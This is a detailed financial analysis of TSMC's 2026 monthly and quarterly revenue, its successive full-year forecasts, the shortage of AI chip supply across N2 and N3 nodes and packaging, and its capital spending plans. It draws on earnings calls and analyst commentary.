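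On 10 August, TSMC (2026) reported July revenue of NT$467.58 billion. To stay within its third-quarter range, it needed to average NT$480–499 billion in August and September. On 10 September, TSMC (2026) reported a monthly record of NT$514.81 billion for August, so September revenue had to fall by at least 6% to keep the quarter within the range. On 8 October, 권 (2026) reported that it had fallen by only 0.6%, to NT$511.86 billion. Revenue for the quarter therefore exceeded the range.

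| 2026 | Revenue | Change on previous month or quarter | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | NT$467.58 billion | +5.6% | +44.7% |
| August | NT$514.81 billion | +10.1% | +53.3% |
| September | NT$511.86 billion | −0.6% | +54.6% |
| Third quarter | NT$1,494.24 billion | +17.6% | +50.9% |
| October | NT$586.89 billion | +14.7% | +59.7% |

In US dollars, third-quarter revenue was $46.72 billion, up 16.2% from the second quarter and 41.2% from a year earlier. Revenue was $1.5 billion above the midpoint of TSMC's forecast range and $0.9 billion above the top. TSMC exceeded the top of its range by more dollars than in any of the previous five quarters, although it exceeded it by a larger percentage in the second quarter of 2025.

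HPC accounted for about four-fifths of the increase from the second quarter. According to 张's transcript of the October call, HPC revenue rose by 22% and reached 68% of the total. Smartphone revenue rose by 10%, helped by Apple's launch of new iPhones with a processor that TSMC makes on N2.

The two newest nodes brought in most of the additional revenue. N2's share of wafer revenue rose from 3% to 8% and N3's from 30% to 33%, while N5's fell from 33% to 28%. Applying these shares to total revenue gives an increase of roughly $2.5 billion for N2 and $3.4 billion for N3, out of a total increase of $6.5 billion. The true amounts are somewhat smaller because total revenue includes more than wafers. By the same calculation, N5 revenue hardly changed, so its share fell mainly because sales of newer nodes grew.

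TSMC's inventory fell by 5 days to 82 days over the quarter as it shipped more wafers. The company had evidently sold some of the stock it built up during the first half.

### The October increase

On 15 October, TSMC raised its full-year growth forecast to about 44% and forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3–54.3 billion. The midpoint, $53.3 billion, was 14% above third-quarter revenue and 58% above revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, an English summary of the call, gives the same figures.

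By then the annual forecast followed almost entirely from the quarterly one. TSMC's revenue for the first nine months was $122.8 billion, already slightly more than in all of 2025. Adding the midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast gives $176.1 billion for the year, or growth of 43.9%, with a range of 43.0% to 44.7%. Headlines such as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) omit the word "around", which covers a range of $2 billion.

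The table lists all four full-year forecasts. The last two columns show what remains of each after subtracting the quarters already reported and the guidance midpoint for the quarter then under way.

| Forecast | Growth in 2026 | Implied revenue in 2026 | Revenue forecast for the quarter under way | Left for later quarters | Growth in those quarters on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | close to 30% | just under $159.2 billion | $34.6–35.8 billion | less than $124.0 billion (three quarters) | less than 28% |
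| 16 April | above 30% | more than $159.2 billion | $39.0–40.2 billion | more than $83.7 billion (two quarters) | more than 25% |
| 16 July | slightly above 40% | slightly more than $171.4 billion | $44.6–45.8 billion | slightly more than $50.1 billion (one quarter) | about 49% or slightly more |
| 15 October | about 44% | about $176.3 billion | $52.3–54.3 billion | none | none |

October's forecast was the first that TSMC could clearly miss in either direction. "Above 30%" would have been right at 31% or at 60%.

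The October increase was worth at most $4.9 billion, much less than July's. About $1.5 billion came from the third quarter, and the rest from a better fourth quarter than the July forecast had implied. TSMC also widened its quarterly guidance range to $2.0 billion for the fourth quarter, from $1.2 billion for each of the first three. Higher sales explain part of this, but the range is also slightly wider as a percentage of its midpoint. TSMC gave no reason in its prepared remarks.

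Year-over-year growth of 58% in the fourth quarter would be by far the fastest of 2026, partly because revenue rose only 1.9% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, leaving a low base for comparison. If fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's $46.72 billion, it would still be 39% higher than a year earlier.

The high level of sales at the end of 2026 will also lift growth in 2027. If quarterly sales stayed at $53.3 billion throughout 2027, they would total $213 billion, 21% more than in 2026. After 44% growth in 2026, TSMC would need to grow only about 16% a year to reach the roughly $275 billion its long-term forecast implies for 2029, compared with about 20% a year on January's figures. Unless growth slows sharply, the long-term forecast looks low. In October, though, Wei said TSMC was being prudent in its plans for 2027, for the same reasons he had given in July.

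### Where the extra $17 billion falls

The difference between April's minimum and the October forecast is almost entirely in the second half.

| 2026 | April's minimum | Results and October forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $35.9 billion | $35.9 billion | none |
| Second quarter | $39.6 billion | $40.2 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| Second half | $83.7 billion | $100.0 billion | +$16.4 billion |
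| Full year | $159.2 billion | $176.1 billion | +$17.0 billion |

About 96% of the extra revenue falls in the second half. Growth there would be about 50%, twice the rate that April's minimum implied.

The April forecast did not divide the second half into quarters, so this comparison assumes steady growth of 3.7% a quarter. On that assumption, the forecast's minimum implied revenue of $41.1 billion in the third quarter and $42.6 billion in the fourth. Actual third-quarter revenue was $5.7 billion higher, and the midpoint of the fourth-quarter guidance is $10.7 billion higher. By this estimate, TSMC had earned a little over a third of the $17 billion by the end of September.

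TSMC's April forecast was a minimum, so the $17 billion gap overstates the company's error. If TSMC privately expected growth of 35%, for example, it underestimated the year's revenue by about $11 billion. The forecast was still correct, since 44% is above 30%, but it gave readers little idea of how large the increase would be.

### October revenue and the rest of the year

October revenue was NT$586.89 billion, a monthly record and 14% above the previous one, set in August. That is $18.5 billion at the exchange rate TSMC assumed for the fourth quarter, NT$31.8 to the US dollar. Revenue for the first ten months was NT$4,485.6 billion, up 43.3% from a year earlier. In US dollars, the ten-month total is about $141.3 billion, found by adding the October figure to the revenue reported for the first nine months.

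The 43.3% growth over the ten months is in NT dollars, so it doesn't confirm TSMC's annual forecast, which is in US dollars. Growth in US dollars was only about 40–41%, because the NT dollar was weaker on average than a year earlier. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the midpoint of its forecast, full-year growth will be about 47% in NT dollars and 44% in US dollars.

The fourth-quarter forecast is equivalent to NT$1,663–1,727 billion. October alone brought in 35% of the midpoint, slightly more than a third. The remaining amount shows how secure each of TSMC's forecasts had become:

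| Target | Average needed in November and December | Compared with October |
|---|---|---|
| 30% growth, the April minimum | NT$284 billion a month | −52% |
| 40% growth, the July minimum | NT$479 billion a month | −18% |
| Bottom of the fourth-quarter range | NT$538 billion a month | −8% |
| 44% growth | NT$557 billion a month | −5% |
| Top of the fourth-quarter range | NT$570 billion a month | −3% |

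TSMC would miss the minimum it forecast in April only if its monthly revenue fell by more than half. Even the July minimum requires less monthly revenue than TSMC has earned in any month since August. TSMC is less certain to meet its October forecast, but sales can fall somewhat from their October level without putting it at risk.

If November and December both matched October, fourth-quarter revenue would be $55.4 billion, about $1.1 billion above the top of the range, and growth for the year would be 45.5%. The NT dollar would have to average about 32.4 to the US dollar, rather than 31.8, for that revenue to fall within the range.

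October may have been unusually strong, however. In 2025, average revenue in November and December was 8% below October's. The same decline in 2026 would give fourth-quarter revenue of about $52.5 billion, near the bottom of the range, and full-year growth of about 43%. But in the second and third quarters of 2026, the first month was the weakest, so one month's revenue can't show whether TSMC will beat its forecast again.

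TSMC is due to report November revenue around 10 December. The year-over-year change is likely to look impressive whatever the result, because revenue averaged only NT$339 billion a month in November and December 2025. Revenue in November and December 2026 needs to be 59–68% higher than a year earlier for the quarter to fall within its forecast range.

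## Demand for AI chips and the limits of supply

TSMC could not make enough advanced chips to meet demand in 2026, so its sales grew only as fast as its output. Most of the growth came from N3 and N2 lines that the company was already running or equipping in April. The N3 factories it announced that month will not produce chips before 2027.

### The reasons given in April

On its April call, TSMC attributed the higher forecast mainly to AI, particularly AI agents. An agent carries out tasks, often in many steps, so it uses more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and each one takes computation. Wei said the shift from chatbots to agents was causing "another step up" in token use.

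Wei also relied on what buyers told him, citing a very strong signal from both TSMC's direct customers and its "customers' customers", mainly cloud companies. When Haas Liu of Bank of America asked what was driving demand for N3, a node in production since 2022, Wei said it was still high-performance computing and AI.

Firm demand for high-end phones was more a reason not to lower the forecast than a reason to raise it. TSMC had already described such phones in January as less sensitive to memory prices, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Smartphone revenue still fell in each of the first two quarters and recovered only in the third.

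In July TSMC added that agents were reviving demand for CPUs, which coordinate the accelerators in a data center. Wei said the company would benefit whichever CPU design won, because almost all the designers were its customers. By October he was also pointing to networking chips and the spread of open-source AI models. According to 张's transcript, he said these models would make AI cheaper to adopt and so increase demand for chips.

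### How much of the growth came from HPC

TSMC's sales by category show how heavily its growth depended on data-center chips. Multiplying each category's share by total revenue gives its approximate sales. HPC's share was 61% in the first quarter and 68% in the third:

- first quarter: 61% × $35.90 billion = $21.9 billion
- third quarter: 68% × $46.72 billion = $31.8 billion

HPC accounted for $9.9 billion of the $10.8 billion rise in total revenue, or about nine-tenths. TSMC rounds revenue shares to whole percentages, so the true proportion could be anywhere from 87% to 95%.

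| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change from first to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | $21.9 billion (61%) | $26.5 billion (66%) | $31.8 billion (68%) | +$9.9 billion |
| Smartphones | $9.3 billion (26%) | $8.8 billion (22%) | $9.8 billion (21%) | +$0.5 billion |
| Everything else | $4.7 billion (13%) | $4.8 billion (12%) | $5.1 billion (11%) | +$0.5 billion |

Some of the $9.9 billion came from products other than AI chips, such as PC chips, which TSMC also counts as HPC. TSMC doesn't publish quarterly sales of AI accelerators, only a long-term growth forecast. In January, it forecast annual growth in the mid-to-high 50s percent from 2024 to 2029, which would multiply accelerator revenue nine- or tenfold.

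Wei became more optimistic about that forecast but didn't replace it. In April he said growth was "toward higher 50s". In July he declined to give a number because it kept rising, but said it was "stronger than what we said before". AlphaSense's summary of the October call again gives a percentage in the mid-to-high fifties and says the true rate is likely higher.

Based on the HPC figures, accelerator sales appear to have grown much faster than 57% in 2026. If HPC's share stays at 68% in the fourth quarter, HPC revenue will rise from $71 billion in 2025 to about $116 billion in 2026. Accelerators brought in roughly $22 billion in 2025, so 57% growth would add only about $13 billion of that $45 billion increase. All other HPC sales would have to grow by about two-thirds to make up the rest. Sales of CPUs and networking chips may have grown that quickly, but sales for the whole group probably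 did not, since it includes PC chips, whose market is weak.

### How TSMC checks demand

TSMC has good reason to doubt its customers' forecasts, because an empty factory is expensive. It told analysts in July that it assesses demand from the top down and from the bottom up. A top-down estimate generally starts with a figure for the whole market, such as planned spending on data centers, and converts it into the number of chips required. A bottom-up estimate adds up individual customers' plans. TSMC did not describe its method in more detail, but comparing two such estimates can show when customers together expect to sell more than the market will buy.

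Wei described this problem on the July call, saying he believed that every customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive. Honest forecasts can also add up to more than real demand because customers compete for the same orders. Suppose a cloud company plans to buy 100 chips, and two designers each expect to win an order for 70. If TSMC made enough chips for both forecasts, it would make 40 too many.

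TSMC also checks whether its customers' chips will go into use. In July Wei said the company was looking at where AI data centers were located, how far construction had progressed and how many server racks there were, to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies in the United States. According to 张's transcript, Wei said the findings were good so far and the cloud companies were well prepared.

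These checks help guard against a build-up of unused chips, but they are weaker evidence about demand several years ahead. Even if a data center is finished and has enough power, its owner may not earn enough from AI to build the next one. Wei expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he was "not very sure" whether there would be a dip before then.

Demand almost certainly exceeded supply, at least in 2026. Robert Sanders, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, said in July that he and others assumed demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30–50% above what TSMC could make, and asked whether the true gap was much larger. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big".

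### How sales could outgrow the April forecast

In April, Wei said repeatedly that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. Yet TSMC now expects second-half revenue to be about $16 billion, or about 20%, higher than the minimum implied by its April forecast. The increase would have to come from factories that were already short of capacity.

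Sales can grow even when supply limits them. TSMC had started building its N2 fabs long before 2026, and their output grew throughout the year. The breakdown by node, calculated in the same way as the HPC figures, shows where sales increased.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change from first to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | little or none | $1.2 billion (3%) | $3.7 billion (8%) | about +$3.7 billion |
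| N3 | $9.0 billion (25%) | $12.1 billion (30%) | $15.4 billion (33%) | +$6.4 billion |
| N5 | $12.9 billion (36%) | $13.3 billion (33%) | $13.1 billion (28%) | +$0.2 billion |
| N7 | $4.7 billion (13%) | $4.4 billion (11%) | $4.7 billion (10%) | none |
| Older nodes | $9.3 billion (26%) | $9.2 billion (23%) | $9.8 billion (21%) | +$0.5 billion |

These amounts are slightly too high, because the percentages are shares of wafer revenue only.

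TSMC's N2 process accounted for about a third of the growth in sales between the first and third quarters. If its share reached 12% in the fourth, it would bring in around $10 billion in the second half. But TSMC was already planning a large N2 ramp in April, and in July it expected N2 to have no larger an effect on the year's gross margin than it had forecast then. Unless N2 became much cheaper to make in the meantime, the ramp was probably close to plan. It explains much of the rise in second-half sales, but not why they rose so far above the April forecast.

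N3 contributed about three-fifths of the growth, more than N2. Its revenue rose 72% in two quarters, before any of the new N3 fabs had opened. TSMC was installing equipment early, temporarily using N7 and N5 capacity for N3, and permanently converting N5 tools to N3 production. Conversion is faster than construction because the building and many of the machines already exist, but it reduces N5 capacity. Yet N5 revenue stayed at about $13 billion a quarter. Either TSMC converted only a small part of its N5 capacity, or greater productivity and higher prices made up for the loss.

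TrendForce, citing unnamed sources in Taiwan's Economic Daily News, reported in August that TSMC started nearly 150,000 N3 wafers a month in the first half and could reach 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter, two to three months sooner than the market expected. The sources put N2 at 50,000–60,000 wafers a month in the first half and more than 80,000 by early in the fourth quarter. Only some of this increase can affect 2026 revenue, because a wafer started in October would probably not reach a customer until 2027.

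Each 1% increase in output per factory is worth up to $1 billion over the second half, so the 1% or 2% productivity gain that Wei mentioned in January would account for at most about $2 billion of the $16 billion.

**Prices and the mix of nodes.** TSMC's revenue can also grow because it earns more per wafer. Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* (2026) lists shipments of 15.94 million 12-inch wafers, up 21%, apparently for the 12 months to March 2026. Revenue over those months rose 37% to $132.8 billion, so revenue per wafer rose about 13%, less than the 20% that analyst Brett Simpson estimated for 2025. In that period, at least, TSMC grew more by selling additional wafers than by earning more on each.

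If the average wafer price rises 13% a year, it rises about 6% in six months, while TSMC's forecast implies that revenue will be 31% higher in the second half than in the first. The average price probably rose faster than usual in 2026, because N2 and N3 together went from 25% of wafer revenue to 41% in two quarters. Even if it rose at twice the 13% rate, more wafers would still account for over half of the revenue growth. A sudden price increase after April is unlikely, given Wei's stated policy of avoiding such increases.

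If TSMC privately expected growth of 35% in April, rather than its published minimum of 30%, about $6 billion of the $16 billion was already in its plans. Higher productivity might account for another $1–2 billion. That leaves roughly $8–9 billion, and additional N3 output is the most likely source of much of it. These figures are estimates, because TSMC has not published a breakdown. Demand was so far ahead of supply that any wafers TSMC made beyond its plan would have sold quickly.

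### The new N3 factories

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches a target, then invests in the next one. In April it made an exception for N3 and announced plans for three more fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. Wei said AI demand was the reason, although phones, cars and the base layers of high-bandwidth memory also use the node.

TSMC plans two new fabs in Tainan, a city in southern Taiwan, with production starting in the first half of 2027 at one and the first half of 2028 at the other. TSMC gave the 2027 date in April. In 张's transcript, Wei says that the fab announced earlier is on schedule and that TSMC has decided to build the other. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* also describes the 2028 factory as an addition to those already planned. AlphaSense's summary of the October call appears to have merged the two, since it gives the 2028 date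 for the new Tainan fab. The summary also says N2 production started in the first quarter of 2025, but TSMC gives the fourth quarter.

| N3 factory | Start of volume production, as planned in April | As planned in October |
|---|---|---|
| New fab in Tainan | first half of 2027 | first half of 2027 |
| Second fab in Arizona | second half of 2027 | third quarter of 2027 |
| Second fab in Japan | 2028 | 2028 |
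| Additional fab in Tainan | not yet announced | first half of 2028 |

None of these fabs could ease the shortage in 2026, and Wei expected supply to remain very tight in 2027. N2 should provide more relief that year. According to Evelyn Yu, a Goldman Sachs analyst, TSMC had projected at a technology event earlier in 2026 that N2 capacity would grow by around 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Wei told her in July that the figure was now higher, and in October he said annual N2 capacity would more than double in 2027.

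### Advanced packaging

TSMC was also short of capacity for the advanced packaging that most AI accelerators need. In April Wei said capacity was very tight and that TSMC was working with outside packaging companies to increase it. By July the shortage was so severe that Wei said "it limits my customers' growth". Test equipment was running short too, because some customers' new products needed more testing.

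The shortage changed how TSMC regarded rivals in packaging. Intel's EMIB technology connects chips through small silicon bridges in the base of the package. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley suggested in April that it might suit very large AI chips better than TSMC's CoWoS. In July Wei said he welcomed the alternative and hoped it would succeed. If Intel packages a chip that TSMC made, TSMC loses the packaging fee but can sell a wafer that the customer might otherwise have no use for. Packaging brings in only a little over a tenth of TSMC's revenue, according to Statementdog, so TSMC usually benefits from this exchange.

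TSMC is also trying to keep its lead in large packages. Engineers measure package size in reticles, and one reticle is the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. In October Wei said TSMC was producing five-reticle packages and developing nine- and fourteen-reticle ones. AlphaSense reports that TSMC had signed an agreement with GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, as part of its plans for packaging supply.

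### Intel, Samsung and Terafab

A long shortage gives customers a reason to try other manufacturers. In April Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to build a chip factory, and noted that Musk's company Tesla had also signed deals with Samsung. Charles Shi of Needham pointed out that Samsung was making Nvidia's new LPU, an AI chip Nvidia had gained through an acquisition. Wei replied that TSMC was already working with the customer on the next version.

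He called Intel a "formidable" competitor but said there were "no shortcuts" in the foundry business. In July he contrasted choosing a foundry with buying milk. A shopper who dislikes one brand can go to another store, but a chip designer has to test the technology, adapt its product and help prepare the capacity, which takes about five years.

This argument is strongest against Terafab. By Wei's estimates, a factory begun in 2026 would take three to five years to build and bring to full production, so it could not take much business from TSMC before 2029. The argument is weaker against Samsung and Intel, which already have factories and experienced engineers. Still, neither took enough business to prevent TSMC from repeatedly raising its 2026 forecast. While TSMC is sold out, losing an order to Samsung may not reduce its sales immediately. The greater risk is that customers who have adapted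 their designs to another foundry will stay there once TSMC has capacity again.

By October Wei was considering working with Terafab in Texas, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). According to 张, TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity and was open to different arrangements as long as it ran the factory itself. The talks had not produced an agreement.

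### What became of the April risks

Conflict in the Middle East threatened supplies of helium and other specialty gases, which chipmakers use in production, and of the imported liquefied natural gas that Taiwan burns to generate electricity. In April TSMC said it had several suppliers and a safety stock of specialty gases, and that the government had secured enough natural gas through at least May. The company expected no disruption in the near term.

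That assessment held up. Neither the company nor the analysts mentioned helium or natural gas on the July call, and second-quarter revenue reached the top of its range. AlphaSense's October summary lists higher prices for materials, labor and equipment but does not link them to the Middle East. Any effect on profit was too small to push gross margin below the April forecast.

Memory stayed expensive, and TSMC's warnings about it became stronger. In April, Wei was "very mindful" of the possible effect on consumer products. In July, he said those markets were already "being challenged", and he repeated the warning in October.

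The risk of weak consumer demand also materialized, but it did little damage to TSMC's total sales. Revenue from everything except HPC was $14.0 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and $15.0 billion in the third, while HPC revenue rose by almost half. Wei said in July that on older nodes, only AI-related chips, such as those that manage power in data centers, were in short supply. Weak sales of cheaper phones and PCs may have eased the AI chip shortage slightly, since TSMC can use the same N3 lines for phone chips and AI chips.

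## The capital spending plan

In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to $60–64 billion, about 50% more than it spent in 2025. Most of that money won't add to chip supply until 2028 or later. The 2026 shortage dates back at least partly to 2023 and 2024, when TSMC cut its spending. Critics argue that this caution held back AI computing.

### What the budget buys

The capital budget pays for buildings, clean rooms (the dust-free halls where chips are made) and the machines inside them. On its July call, TSMC gave a rough split of the 2026 budget. The amounts below apply that split to the $62 billion midpoint.

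| Use | Share of budget | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced process technologies | 70–80% | $43–50 billion |
| Specialty technologies | about 10% | $6 billion |
| Advanced packaging, testing, mask making and others | 10–20% | $6–12 billion |

Specialty technologies are mostly older nodes adapted for products such as image sensors. Masks are the plates that carry a chip's pattern. Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs suggested that TSMC report packaging separately, but Wei said the company needed flexibility to move money to whichever machines were limiting production.

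Little of this spending adds to supply in the year TSMC makes it. Wei said in January that the 2026 budget would contribute "almost none" to that year's supply and "a little bit" in 2027, and that TSMC was looking to 2028 and 2029 (quoted in *TSMC Risk*, from Ben Thompson's technology newsletter Stratechery). For example, TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab by April 2026 but doesn't expect volume production there until the third quarter of 2027.

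### How spending reaches the accounts

TSMC pays for a machine in cash but deducts the cost from profit gradually, as depreciation, starting when the machine is ready for use. A $100 million machine with a five-year life adds $20 million a year to costs until it is fully depreciated. Five years is a reasonable assumption for TSMC's equipment, since some of the N3 tools in use since late 2022 will be fully depreciated by 2027.

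Because of this delay, TSMC's extra spending in 2026 has little effect on that year's profit. The budget is 47–56% above 2025 spending, while Huang expected depreciation to rise by a high-teens percentage. If TSMC depreciated the full $62 billion over five years, the charge would be $12.4 billion a year, or 7% of its expected 2026 revenue. The actual charge is probably lower because buildings last longer than machines.

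TSMC can pay for all of this from its own operations. In 2025, it generated NT$2.3 trillion in cash and spent NT$1.3 trillion on factories and equipment, which left about NT$1 trillion. In the first nine months of 2026, it generated NT$2.40 trillion and spent NT$1.29 trillion, which left about NT$1.1 trillion, more than in all of 2025. At the end of September, it held $126 billion in cash and securities, twice the year's capital budget.

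### The increases in April and July

In April, TSMC moved its capital spending forecast to the high end of January's range, at most $2 billion above the midpoint. Wei explained that demand kept rising and that the company was trying to "pull in" equipment, or get it delivered earlier than planned. It was also speeding up clean room construction.

Earlier deliveries may only move spending from one year to another, as when a machine due in January 2027 arrives in December 2026. Huang's forecast for the next three years was better evidence of a larger plan. On the April call, TSMC put its capital spending over the previous three years at $101 billion, so $56 billion in one year would be 55% of that. Huang expected spending over the next three years to be "significantly higher" than in the previous three, although he declined to give a figure when Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked for one.

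The July increase was larger and put the midpoint $8 billion above January's. Huang now expected spending over the next three years to be "even more significantly higher". Morningstar interpreted the increase as a response to the largest cloud companies raising their own budgets for 2027.

Wei attributed the increase to rising demand and higher equipment prices. He didn't say how much each contributed, but higher prices could account for a good part of it. A 5% price rise on a $56 billion program would add $2.8 billion without buying any more machines. That is almost half of the $6 billion difference between April's figure and the new midpoint.

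张 reports that in October TSMC kept the budget at $60–64 billion and said it was too early to give figures for later years. It repeated that total spending from 2026 to 2028 would be significantly higher than in the previous three years. This commits the company to little, because after spending $62 billion in 2026, it would pass the previous three years' total of $101 billion by spending just over $39 billion in 2027 and 2028 combined. Holding spending at $62 billion a year would bring the total to $186 billion, 84% more than in the previous three years.

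TSMC's other comments suggest that it plans to spend more than that. Wei said in July that the budget would continue to increase. In October the company expected future spending to be much higher than it was then, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

### The extra $100 billion for Arizona

On the July call, Wei also announced that TSMC would invest another $100 billion in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. The money is for advanced packaging plants and fabs for N2 and newer nodes. Wei thought it would pay for "four or more" additional fabs and packaging plants in total.

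The $265 billion is a long-term commitment, separate from the annual budget. It equals more than four years of TSMC's worldwide spending at the 2026 rate, and the company was building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan at the same time. When Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna asked whether the new $100 billion would take three years or five, Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers' demand. The announcement shows where TSMC intends to expand, but not how much it will spend in any particular year.

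### Spending by quarter

TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025. That leaves a large amount for the fourth quarter:

60 − 40.6 = $19.4 billion

64 − 40.6 = $23.4 billion

The table compares each quarter's spending with its revenue. The last column is capital intensity, or capital spending divided by revenue.

| 2026 | Capital spending | Revenue | Capital intensity |
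|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $11.1 billion | $35.9 billion | 31% |
| Second quarter | $15.7 billion | $40.2 billion | 39% |
| Third quarter | $13.8 billion | $46.7 billion | 30% |
| Fourth quarter, implied by October's forecasts | $19.4–23.4 billion | $53.3 billion (midpoint) | 36–44% |
| Full year, October forecast | $60–64 billion | $176.1 billion | 34–36% |

To reach even the bottom of its range, TSMC has to spend 24% more in the fourth quarter than in the second, its highest quarter so far. If fourth-quarter spending only matched the second quarter's, the year's total would be $56.3 billion, roughly what TSMC forecast in April, so nearly all of the July increase depends on the fourth quarter.

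TSMC may well manage it, since quarterly spending varies with when machines arrive and when the company pays for them. A shortfall in 2026 would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that TSMC had become more cautious or that a supplier had delivered some machines in January instead of December.

### Capital intensity and the promise to outgrow spending

The budget rose during the year, but so did the revenue forecast, and capital intensity ended up where it had been in April.

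| Forecast | Capital budget | Change on 2025 | Implied revenue | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | $52–56 billion | +27–37% | just under $159.2 billion | about 33–35% |
| 16 April | toward $56 billion | up to +37% | more than $159.2 billion | about 35% at most |
| 16 July | $60–64 billion | +47–56% | slightly more than $171.4 billion | about 35–37% |
| 15 October | $60–64 billion | +47–56% | about $176.1 billion | about 34–36% |

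TSMC's capital intensity in 2025 was 33%. In April, Sunny Lin of UBS asked how spending would grow compared with revenue in the coming years. Huang replied that revenue had grown faster than spending in the past few years and that "if we do our job right" it would keep doing so. He therefore expected no sudden surge in capital intensity.

He has been right about the surge, but capital spending should grow faster than revenue in 2026, by at least 47% compared with about 44%. Spending also grew slightly faster in 2025, by 37% compared with 35.9%. The 37% increase implies that spending was about $30 billion in 2024, so it will have grown by roughly 100–115% between 2024 and 2026, while revenue will have grown by about 95%.

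The comparison is somewhat unfair to Huang, because spending takes several years to produce revenue. Much of TSMC's 2026 revenue comes from fabs it paid for in earlier years, including 2023 and 2024, when it spent only about $30 billion a year. On that basis, revenue has grown far faster than the investment behind it.

The larger budgets of 2026 and later will make it harder to keep capital intensity from rising. TSMC's long-term forecast implies revenue of about $275 billion in 2029, 56% more than in 2026. Capital spending will grow by nearly the same percentage in 2026 alone. Capital intensity will rise unless revenue exceeds the long-term forecast, which looks likely, or spending levels off.

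If quarterly sales stayed flat, revenue would grow 21% in 2027, and capital spending could rise to about $75 billion without growing faster than revenue. That is also the average of the analysts' estimates that 张 cites from Bloomberg.

To get more out of its existing assets, TSMC is converting N5 tools to N3 and plans to close two old fabs that use smaller wafers, giving some of the space to advanced products. It is waiting until 2030 to adopt High-NA EUV, the newest and most precise generation of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. Wei told analysts in October that the technology would be mature by then and its cost suitable for mass production. Asked whether adopting it later than some competitors put TSMC at a disadvantage, he said no.

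### Whether TSMC spent too little

According to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, TSMC makes more than 90% of the advanced logic chips in AI servers. If it builds too few fabs, AI companies have almost no other supplier for these chips.

In *TSMC Risk*, published in January 2026, Thompson blames the present shortage on TSMC's flat budgets in earlier years, since fabs take years to build. TSMC's spending jumped in 2021, then stayed roughly flat and fell in both 2023 and 2024, even though ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the big cloud companies soon began to invest heavily in AI. Thompson writes that TSMC "didn't buy the hype" and calls the company a brake on the AI buildout. He cites executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta who told investors that demand exceeded what they could supply, and concludes that the shortage had already cost them revenue.

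Thompson calls TSMC's behavior "extremely rational", given a foundry's high fixed costs, but complains that its caution shifts the risk to its customers. TSMC avoids the danger of empty factories, while the cloud companies lose sales for lack of chips. He says only competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC invest more.

Some analysts on TSMC's calls share part of this concern. In July, Lin said it was "essential" for the company to show more determination to expand, and Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan said a very long shortage was not desirable for TSMC itself.

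Wei's defense is that TSMC decides carefully because mistakes are expensive. In January he admitted he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and said that investing more than $50 billion without care would be "a big disaster". In July he said TSMC's judgment "might not be correct", but that the company had made it carefully.

박 reports that by October chip stocks in Asia had fallen sharply on doubts about whether AI companies could keep financing their data centers and on calls to slow AI development. TSMC answered that it saw no sign of weaker demand. It estimated that demand still exceeded supply after allowing for the cloud companies' finances, and it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

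By a rough calculation, if everything TSMC bought in 2026 stood idle, depreciation of $12.4 billion a year would lower its operating margin from about 59% to 52%, a manageable drop. If three years of spending at the same rate were wasted, the charge would be about $37 billion a year and the margin would fall to around 37%. Sales from the rest of the business would then have to fall by more than a third before TSMC made a loss, even if it could cut none of its other costs. A deep slump in AI spending might cause such a fall, since it would also leave older fabs underused and push down prices. Wei's fear therefore makes sense for several years of overbuilding, but much less for a single year.

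The shortage also costs TSMC money. N3 and N2 brought in about $19 billion in the third quarter. If demand for them was 30–50% above supply, as Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank assumed, TSMC missed roughly $6–10 billion in sales. At its average gross margin, that is $4–6 billion of gross profit. By comparison, if a year's worth of equipment sat idle, its depreciation would be about $3 billion a quarter. The comparison is crude because customers may overstate what they want and new capacity earns lower margins at first, but it suggests that at 2026 levels of demand, building too little cost TSMC at least as much as building too much would have.

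In hindsight, Thompson is probably right that TSMC invested too little in 2023 and 2024, and it clearly has the money to invest more now. According to 박, TSMC said its total capacity had historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, which is slow compared with the growth in AI demand. But it is harder to show that the decision was wrong at the time. In 2023 the company would have had to bet tens of billions of dollars on a market only months old. Even in 2025, AI accelerators made up less than a fifth of its revenue.

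Thompson's prediction that the brake would tighten looks weaker. He based it on a budget that was 32% above 2025 at the midpoint, a slower increase than the year before, but the July budget raised that figure to 52%. By April he already thought TSMC had become convinced about AI, and he was struck by how specifically Wei had talked about AI agents, according to Ray Data Co's *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026), a set of notes on his later essay.

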